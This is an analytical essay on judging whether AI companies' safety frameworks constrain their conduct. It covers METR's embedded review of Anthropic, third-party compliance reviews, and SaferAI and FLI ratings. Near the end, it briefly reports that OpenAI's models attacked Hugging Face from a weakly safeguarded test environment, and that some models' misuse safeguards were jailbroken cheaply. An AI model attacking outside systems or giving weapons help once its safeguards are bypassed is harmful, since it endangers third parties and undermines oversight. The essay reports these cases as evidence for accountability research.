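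Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's reversal also made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another, and some observers concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic has little reason to consider its rivals' credibility when it decides whether to rewrite a promise, so it may make a change that does the company little harm but does much more to everybody trying to make voluntary commitments work.

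## How can an outsider tell a substantive framework from a reputational one?

A substantive framework constrains what a company does, even when complying is against the company's interests, while a reputational one mainly affects how people see the company, whatever the company intended. The two can look identical on a website, and no single sign separates them, so an outsider can look for the eight markers below. The first four are visible in what the company publishes about its rules, and the other four only in its conduct.

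| Marker | Question to ask | Where to look | How a company can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable thresholds | Would two outsiders agree on whether a model had crossed one? | The framework | Pick a number no model will reach soon, or make its use optional |
| Safeguards specified in advance | What must be in place before the next threshold? | The framework | List safeguards it already has, or promise "appropriate" ones |
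| A named decision-maker who can say no | Who can stop a release, and who can dismiss that person? | The framework and the board's rules | Set up a committee that only advises |
| Reasoned change log | Does it show every weakened duty beside the old wording? | The log and the old versions | Announce the additions and file the deletions under "clarified" |
| Independent review with the right to publish | Has the reviewer published anything the company disliked? | The reviewer's reports and contract terms | Choose a friendly reviewer or a narrow question |
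| Admission of past failures | Did the company disclose the failure before anyone else did? | System cards and incident reports | Confess to failures that are small, old or already public |
| Money and staff committed | How much, for how long, and out of what total? | Budgets, headcounts, securities filings | Relabel ordinary product work as safety |
| A costly decision traceable to the framework | What did the company give up, and which clause required it? | Launch records and the text in force at the time | Credit the framework with a delay that had another cause |

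### Why conduct deserves more weight

Any company can copy the textual markers from a rival's framework or from the model framework that METR publishes. Their presence is therefore weak evidence that a framework is substantive, though their absence is fairly strong evidence that it isn't.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose half of all frameworks are substantive, and that 90 percent of those have measurable thresholds. Suppose 75 percent of reputational frameworks have them too, because thresholds are easy to write. Finding thresholds then raises the chance that a framework is substantive from 50 percent to only 55 percent, while finding none lowers it to 29 percent. With costly decisions, presence is stronger evidence than absence. If 40 percent of substantive frameworks have led to such a decision, against 5 percent of reputational ones, finding one raises the chance from 50 percent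 to 89 percent. Finding none lowers it only to 39 percent, since many sincere companies won't have faced the choice yet.

So the text is mainly useful for identifying frameworks that aren't substantive, and a company's conduct is more useful for confirming that one is. But an outsider still needs the text to interpret the conduct. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model in November 2026 is some evidence about its leaders but very little about its RSP, which didn't require the delay. The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025 are better evidence about the framework, because a clause already in force called for them.

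A decision that required the company to give something up should count most among the conduct markers, followed by an independent finding that the company would rather not have seen published. Admissions count for less, because companies often make them after somebody else has found the problem. Spending would be a good marker if companies reported it comparably, but at present they choose what to call safety, and a large sum may be a small share of total spending.

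### Grading the text and checking compliance

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) is the best-known attempt to make such judgements systematic. It has seven criteria, broken down into 21 indicators, and graders mark each criterion from A to F. Two criteria, credibility and robustness, concern whether the framework would keep risk low if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company is likely to follow it. Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders could find out either of these things.

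The rubric covers most of what is in the table above, but a grader working from public documents can judge some criteria much better than others. Judging credibility largely takes reading and expertise, while compliance depends on what staff do day to day. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggest applying the rubric through surveys, audits, or Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, see one another's reasoning and then grade again. An audit could check compliance, whereas a survey or a Delphi study would mostly collect informed guesses about it.

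Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe what a third-party check might involve. They distinguish a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. A company with a weak framework could still pass a compliance review by following it.

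They also describe three levels of ambition, and the lowest shows how easily a company could fake this marker. In a "minimalist" review, one of the big four accounting firms looks at documents such as organization charts and public statements. The company announces that the review took place but delays nothing, whatever the reviewer found, so it could fail every year and still truthfully advertise an outside review.

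The middle level is much harder to fake. Once a year, an accounting firm and a specialist in testing AI models interview staff and read internal reports. They turn the framework into a list of controls and check whether the company has put each one in place. The company publishes the overall result and does not take certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. At the top level, reviewers can also examine technical systems, and the public gets a summary report.

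Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have both promised a compliance review. Anthropic's clause doesn't require it to publish the result, or to delay anything if the result is bad. On those two points the clause is no stronger than the minimalist version, although Anthropic could choose to do more.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further with METR than its framework seems to require. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), posted on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions within predefined categories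 of sensitive information, and that Anthropic decides whether something belongs in one of those categories.

The last of these terms got less attention than the others. Boero (2026) told French readers in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. That was true of METR's conclusions but not of much of its evidence.

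METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, starting in August, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

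Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would be useful to a rival. But the missing evidence also bears on whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for automated AI research. METR's estimate doesn't settle this question because its baseline differs from the policy's, and outsiders can't redo the calculation.

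The arrangement did reveal something the public would otherwise have missed. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

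An earlier finding was also unwelcome. In May, METR (2026) concluded in a published review that Anthropic's February Risk Report had not adequately supported its case about the danger of automated research. METR expected Anthropic to change the public text as a result. A reviewer hired only for appearances would probably not have published this review, or the doubts METR raised in November about the early warning threshold.

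In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and too little independence. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, or family ties, romantic relationships or shared homes with its staff, but it doesn't bar friendships. Gyges thinks the rules that apply to accountants would probably disqualify METR.

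METR's published findings are fairly good evidence against the worry that it would go easy on its friends, but they don't address METR's lack of authority over the companies. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside banks, but an AI company can send its evaluators away, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

Payment raises a similar problem with Anthropic's other evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The field is also small. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published its guide to California's AI law, one of Ziosi's co-authors on the guide worked at Anthropic and one of its advisers worked at OpenAI.

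### What METR would have to produce

The arrangement would be a strong sign of a substantive framework only if METR reported on the framework itself. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments, but METR's first product measured the pace of research instead. A report that checked Anthropic's compliance with each clause of the RSP and named any breaches would be much better evidence, especially if Anthropic then changed a decision because of it.

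Readers would also need enough evidence to check METR's reasoning. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that outsiders should only have to trust evaluators to be honest, not to judge hard scientific questions correctly. Publishing the evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. The November assessment fell well short of this standard, by Anthropic's choice rather than METR's.

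If Anthropic can't publish the evidence, it could let somebody else read it in confidence, as a UK House of Commons committee has asked. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic says it is worried about helping other developers, and sharing the report in confidence would largely address that. A parliamentary committee may not be the ideal reader, though, since it has few specialists and its members have political interests.

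It would also help if the terms let someone other than Anthropic decide disputed redactions and gave METR an explicit right to announce that it had left and why. A right to publish would not help much if the company could end the work before there was anything to publish. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, participants could withdraw without anyone being told. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" for reasons like this one.

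### Three frameworks compared

The table below applies the markers to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The entries on xAI's text refer to its August 2025 framework. "Unknown" means outsiders can't tell from what is public.

| Marker | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable thresholds | RSP 3.4: partly. The pace of AI progress is measurable in principle, but the weapons thresholds need judgement | Preparedness Framework: partly. Levels described in words and judged "holistically" | Framework as METR quoted it: numerical, but xAI "may" use them |
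| Safeguards specified in advance | RSP 3.4: yes for ASL-3, mostly recommendations to the industry beyond that | Preparedness Framework: partly. OpenAI specifies the Critical standard only when it needs it | Framework as METR quoted it: procedures, also optional |
| Decision-maker who can say no | RSP 3.4: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and trust in some cases | Preparedness Framework: leadership, which the board can reverse. Advisers can't block | METR's 2025 comparison: some form of accountability. Real power to stop a release: unknown |
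| Reasoned change log | RSP 3.4 changelog: yes, with gaps | April 2025 announcement: partly. Goldman and Kahn reported a dropped test that a former employee called a quiet change | Draft and final texts: capability thresholds disappeared between them |
| Independent review with the right to publish | METR's November assessment: yes, heavily redacted | Cotra: METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Routine testing is at OpenAI's discretion | METR's 2026 pilot: xAI did not take part. Private reviews: unknown |
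| Admission of past failures | Announcement of RSP 3.0: yes, on parts of the old policy | OpenAI's account of the attack: yes, afterwards. California disputes how much it disclosed | Gallagher: xAI published a poor honesty score but denied that its limit applied |
| Money and staff committed | Anthropic's Accenture announcement: at least $1 billion expected over five years. Share of spending: unknown | OpenAI's estimate: monitoring costs about 20 percent of the computing it covers. Total: unknown | Unknown |
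| Costly decision traceable to the framework | ASL-3 announcement, May 2025: yes | August 2026 posts: probably. The attack was also a reason for the pause | Gallagher: released a model that scored over its own limit. Decisions to hold back: unknown |

Anthropic does best, with its largest lead in independent review. It and OpenAI are closer on costly decisions than the wording of their frameworks suggests. OpenAI's pause in August probably cost more than Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, but the safeguards are easier to trace to a clause in the company's framework. xAI has the most precise numbers but the weakest record, which is a good reason not to give a high score for numbers alone.

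The row on money and staff is the emptiest and the easiest for companies to fill, since a yearly count of the staff working on safeguards would reveal few secrets. The minimum staffing that Williams and Freund proposed would have helped. They also wanted Anthropic to help create the outside organizations it said didn't exist, and the Accenture deal partly does that. But Anthropic expects to spend the $1 billion on building capacity for outside evaluation, so the figure doesn't show how many of its own people work on the safeguards in the RSP.

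### Where the markers mislead

A reputational framework could pass several of these tests. A company might blame its framework for a delay that engineering problems had already caused, or apply an expensive safeguard because a large customer wanted it. An outsider can best guard against this by checking that the relevant clause predates the action and asking whether the company would have done the same thing without it. The answer isn't obvious for OpenAI's August pause, since the Hugging Face attack might well have led the company to stop training even without a framework.

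Even an honest review can mislead. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and evaluators' independence. A competent reviewer using tests that don't work will produce false reassurance, which a company can then quote in good faith.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a careful company because it publishes little. Some secrecy is sensible, since reviewers can misuse what they learn. Homewood and colleagues describe someone from Amazon Web Services who spotted a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to get at the bank Capital One's data. Outside reviews also have fixed costs that a small developer may be unable to afford.

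If Google did run the risk tests it says it ran on its updated Deep Think mode, it was careful but bad at showing it. Outsiders can't tell whether it ran them, but a reviewer with access could. Under the middle level that Homewood and colleagues describe, a company in this position could keep the details private and publish only the overall result.

Until a quiet company does something like that, how an outsider should treat it depends on what they have to decide. A legislator deciding whether to rely on voluntary frameworks should give no credit for care that nobody can see. Someone who wants to accuse the company of safety-washing needs more evidence than its silence, because a company that makes few safety claims has little to exaggerate.

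## Do safety ratings reward well-written frameworks over well-followed ones?

People without time to read safety frameworks can look up a score instead. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scores the wording of frameworks, so its ratings reward good writing by design. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also grades what companies do, but much of its evidence for that comes from what they publish.

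### How SaferAI scores a framework

Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A framework gets one of seven marks on each criterion, from 0% if it never mentions the practice to 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 marks, so readers can check them.

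In SaferAI's study, Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and calls them aspirational, so the low scores partly reflect a high standard. A company that thinks aviation is a poor model for AI could reasonably dispute its score. Siméon Campos, who co-authored the study and was lead author of the paper from which the criteria come, called RSPs "risk management done wrong" in 2023.

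Anthropic's 34% score is for version 2.2 of the RSP, which still contained the pause commitment. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the older score shouldn't be used to judge Anthropic's current policy. SaferAI scored the RSP instead of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework because the RSP was more comprehensive, but the compliance framework is probably the one California can enforce.

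### Points for wording

Suppose a company had the median score in each group: 16% for identifying risks, 17% for analysing them, 21% for treating them and 20% for governance. Its total would be 18.5%. If it then copied the best clause from any rival's framework on each governance criterion, its governance score would rise to 75% and its total to 32%, one point behind OpenAI. It would earn those points as soon as it published the text and keep them even if it never appointed a risk officer or hired an auditor.

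Some marks reward a framework's wording over the company's practice. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 10% for "tone from the top" but gave xAI 50%, partly because xAI's framework states that the company "seriously considers safety and security". Yet the Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that there was no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

OpenAI got 90% for having an advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group. It got 50% on a separate criterion about challenging management, where it lost marks for letting leadership act without the group. Dividing a framework into 65 parts makes the scoring easier to check, but a company can earn a high mark for a committee with little power.

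SaferAI admits that it may overrate companies that make detailed commitments and don't follow them, and gives the example of xAI releasing Grok 4 without a model card. It may also underrate companies whose internal practices are better than their documents. The criteria also don't test quality, so a company could score well for setting thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model.

These warnings don't always reach readers. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported an earlier release of the scores under a headline about practices, although SaferAI had read only policies. SaferAI's own scale encourages this mistake, because a mark of 90% is supposed to mean that implementation "appears complete, robust, and mature", which nobody can judge by reading a framework.

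G42 came third with 24%, and SaferAI discloses that it contributed to writing G42's framework. Its advice may have improved the framework, but an adviser who knows the criteria can also help a company write a document that meets them, even if no one intends to inflate the score.

G42 was one of several companies outside the leading group to write strong clauses. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI received the highest mark. SaferAI suggests that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that companies with less capable models can promise more because they face less pressure to carry out their promises. For example, a company can easily promise to stop at a dangerous threshold if none of its models will come near it.

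An advantage of scoring the text is that it can catch a weakened promise before the company takes advantage of it. SaferAI lowered xAI's marks when the company changed "would" to "may" in several places in August 2025. It also lowered Google DeepMind's marks for version 3.0 of its framework, which replaced three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function". The earlier version also gave doubling the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous level of ability, and the new version dropped the number. A rating based only on conduct might have stayed the same until Google acted on the looser text.

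### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

For the institute's Summer 2026 index, staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. Safety frameworks are only one of the index's six equally weighted domains. Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

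Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI's average was 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. That score is listed as a C in the index's main table but as a C+ in a passage of the text.

The index comes closest to comparing what companies say with what they do in its treatment of whistleblowers. Separate indicators cover how much of its whistleblowing policy a company has published, the policy's quality, and the company's record. The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. For example, they thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Most of a safety framework is harder to grade this way, because journalists and former employees seldom know whether a company met an internal testing requirement.

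The institute acknowledges that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful. It also struggles to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. It doesn't assess the security of model weights, one of the main safeguards in most frameworks, because companies rarely publish the details.

SaferAI and the institute both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second on frameworks, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears because the institute built its Safety Frameworks domain on SaferAI's indicators and used evidence SaferAI supplied. The institute's own reviewers did the grading, so the two ratings can still disagree, but an omission in SaferAI's criteria could easily affect both.

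### Google DeepMind and Meta

Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), covers testing, research, security and planning as well as written policy. In July 2025 it gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5%. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%. It quotes AI Lab Watch's scores for the two companies as 20% and 5%.

SaferAI attributes Meta's higher score to more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relied more on discretionary language. AI Lab Watch gave 27% of its weight to whether companies assess dangerous capabilities, and in that category Google DeepMind scored 29% and Meta 1%. That difference accounts for nearly half of the gap between their total scores, and safety research accounts for about another quarter.

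This is the best example of a well-written framework outscoring a company's visible work. AI Lab Watch measured companies against Stein-Perlman's own list of desirable actions, so the example doesn't prove that Meta broke its framework. Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* says that Stein-Perlman doesn't feel great about the numbers but thinks they are much better than nothing. One reader asked what a score of 37% or 100% would mean, which is a fair question about all of these ratings.

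### Do companies with better frameworks do less harm?

The institute's index grades the same nine companies on Safety Frameworks and on Current Harms, so comparing the two sets of grades provides a rough check. In the table below, companies with the same grade each get the average of the ranks they span.

| Company | Safety Frameworks | Rank | Current Harms | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 1 | B- | 1 |
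| OpenAI | C+ | 2 | C | 2.5 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 3 | C | 2.5 |
| Meta | C- | 4 | D- | 6.5 |
| xAI | D | 5 | F | 8.5 |
| Z.ai | D- | 6.5 | C- | 4.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 6.5 | C- | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek | F | 8.5 | D- | 6.5 |
| Mistral | F | 8.5 | F | 8.5 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The calculation here subtracts the average rank, 5, from every rank, multiplies each company's two results together and adds up the products, which gives 43. Dividing 43 by √(59 × 58), where 59 and 58 are the two domains' sums of squared differences from the average rank, gives a correlation of about 0.74.

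That is a fairly strong correlation, but it depends on the top three companies. When the other six are ranked on their own, it falls to about 0.06, or practically no relationship. Z.ai and Alibaba had published no framework, yet they did better on harms than Meta and xAI, which had.

Six companies are too few to support a conclusion either way. Leaving out Mistral as well would change 0.06 to −0.38, while leaving out xAI instead would change it to 0.47. With six companies, statisticians would usually want a figure of nearly 0.9 before ruling out chance. The 0.74 for all nine is less likely to be due to chance, but the top three might do well in both domains because they spend more on safety, whatever their frameworks require.

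The Current Harms domain is also a poor measure of whether frameworks work. Its indicators include general safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, military use and publicly reported incidents. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children, and Meta over its record on children's safety. These harms are grave, but frameworks mostly address catastrophes such as biological attacks. A company could therefore score well or badly in this domain whether or not it follows its framework.

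The index's Risk Assessment domain is more relevant, since it covers the tests companies have carried out. Its rank correlation with Safety Frameworks is about 0.95 for all nine companies and 0.87 without the top three. This suggests that companies with better frameworks also do more testing. However, reviewers learned about the tests largely from the companies' own reports and survey answers, so both grades may partly reflect how much a company publishes.

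### Testing the models directly

A rater can depend less on companies' documents by trying to break their models' safeguards. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

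Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models' safeguards held, also lead both ratings of frameworks. The ratings therefore seem to partly reflect how well misuse safeguards work, though a comparison of four models can't show that the frameworks caused the difference. Google ranked third on frameworks in the institute's index, so its result is a reason to be cautious about grades based on documents.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for 54 models on chemical and biological misuse. That would allow a better comparison with framework scores, although models from the same company are not independent. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything would not score well.

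None of these tests can show whether a company keeps its promises about internal work. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a test environment that had weaker safeguards than its products, so a rating based on those products could have missed the weakness.

### Lessons from environmental and social ratings

Investors have used ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct for much longer. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six rating agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found that their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.54. More than half of the disagreement arose because agencies measured the same things differently. An agency's overall opinion of a company also seemed to influence its marks on particular points. The same could happen in the institute's index if a reviewer who admires a company's research also grades its framework.

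More disclosure doesn't necessarily settle such disagreements. Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022) that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. A longer report gives raters more to interpret, and they may not agree on what counts as good performance.

The amount a company publishes can also distort its rating. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything companies had made public, including system cards and research papers. SaferAI later rated only the frameworks, partly because the old approach could favour larger companies that publish more. The change made the comparison fairer but removed most of the evidence about what companies had done.

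### Can ratings get companies to disclose more?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, defends the index partly by pointing to the companies that answer its survey. He told Axios that companies showed little interest at first but more than half took part in 2026, which he said "shows that they care."

The number of respondents has stopped rising, though. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five of the eight companies had taken part in the December 2025 edition. Five of nine took part in 2026, when xAI failed to respond for the first time since the index began.

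The five companies that answered the survey in 2026 were also the five highest-ranked. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer questions, but answering can also raise a grade, because the survey lets a company fill gaps in the public evidence and taking part is itself one of the indicators. Z.ai, which responded, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. Tegmark is probably right that the companies care, but they may care mainly about their grades.

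Still, companies have disclosed more about some policies since the Future of Life Institute began asking about them for its index. In July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so after press reports about its restrictive terms, according to the Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). By June 2026, Anthropic had published its policy too, and Google DeepMind and Meta had shared policy details or related material. The index may have encouraged these disclosures, but so may new laws and bad publicity.

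Answering reviewers' questions can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of models. It indicated that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the reviewers recommended that it evaluate the risks of internal use earlier. Ratings should encourage this kind of disclosure, but if reviewers penalize an admission more than a blank answer, companies will learn not to answer.

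The index also gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. The institute, which rates the companies, lists that statement among its own projects. Agreeing with the rater's campaign has little to do with how well a company keeps its own promises.

### What audit data would add

To judge whether a company follows its framework, a rater most needs a list of the commitments that came due during the year, showing whether the company met each one. An auditor with access to internal records could supply this list without revealing how the company builds its models. For a capability threshold, the auditor could report when the company ran the required tests, whether the results required a safeguard, and whether that safeguard was in place on time.

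The compliance rate should appear beside the score for wording, not averaged with it. A reader who saw only the compliance rate would prefer a company that met all five of its easy duties (100 percent) to one that met 18 out of 20 difficult ones (90 percent). Duties that never took effect should also have their own column, because a company that was never required to pause has not shown that it would.

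Raters will also need auditors who are free to publish. All twelve companies scored 0% on SaferAI's criterion about letting outside evaluators report without interference. METR's access to Anthropic has since improved in this respect, although Anthropic still decides what METR must redact. The institute cites an Illinois law, SB 315, as a new source of compulsory independent audits. How much such audits improve the ratings will depend on whether the public sees results for individual duties or only a statement that the company passed.
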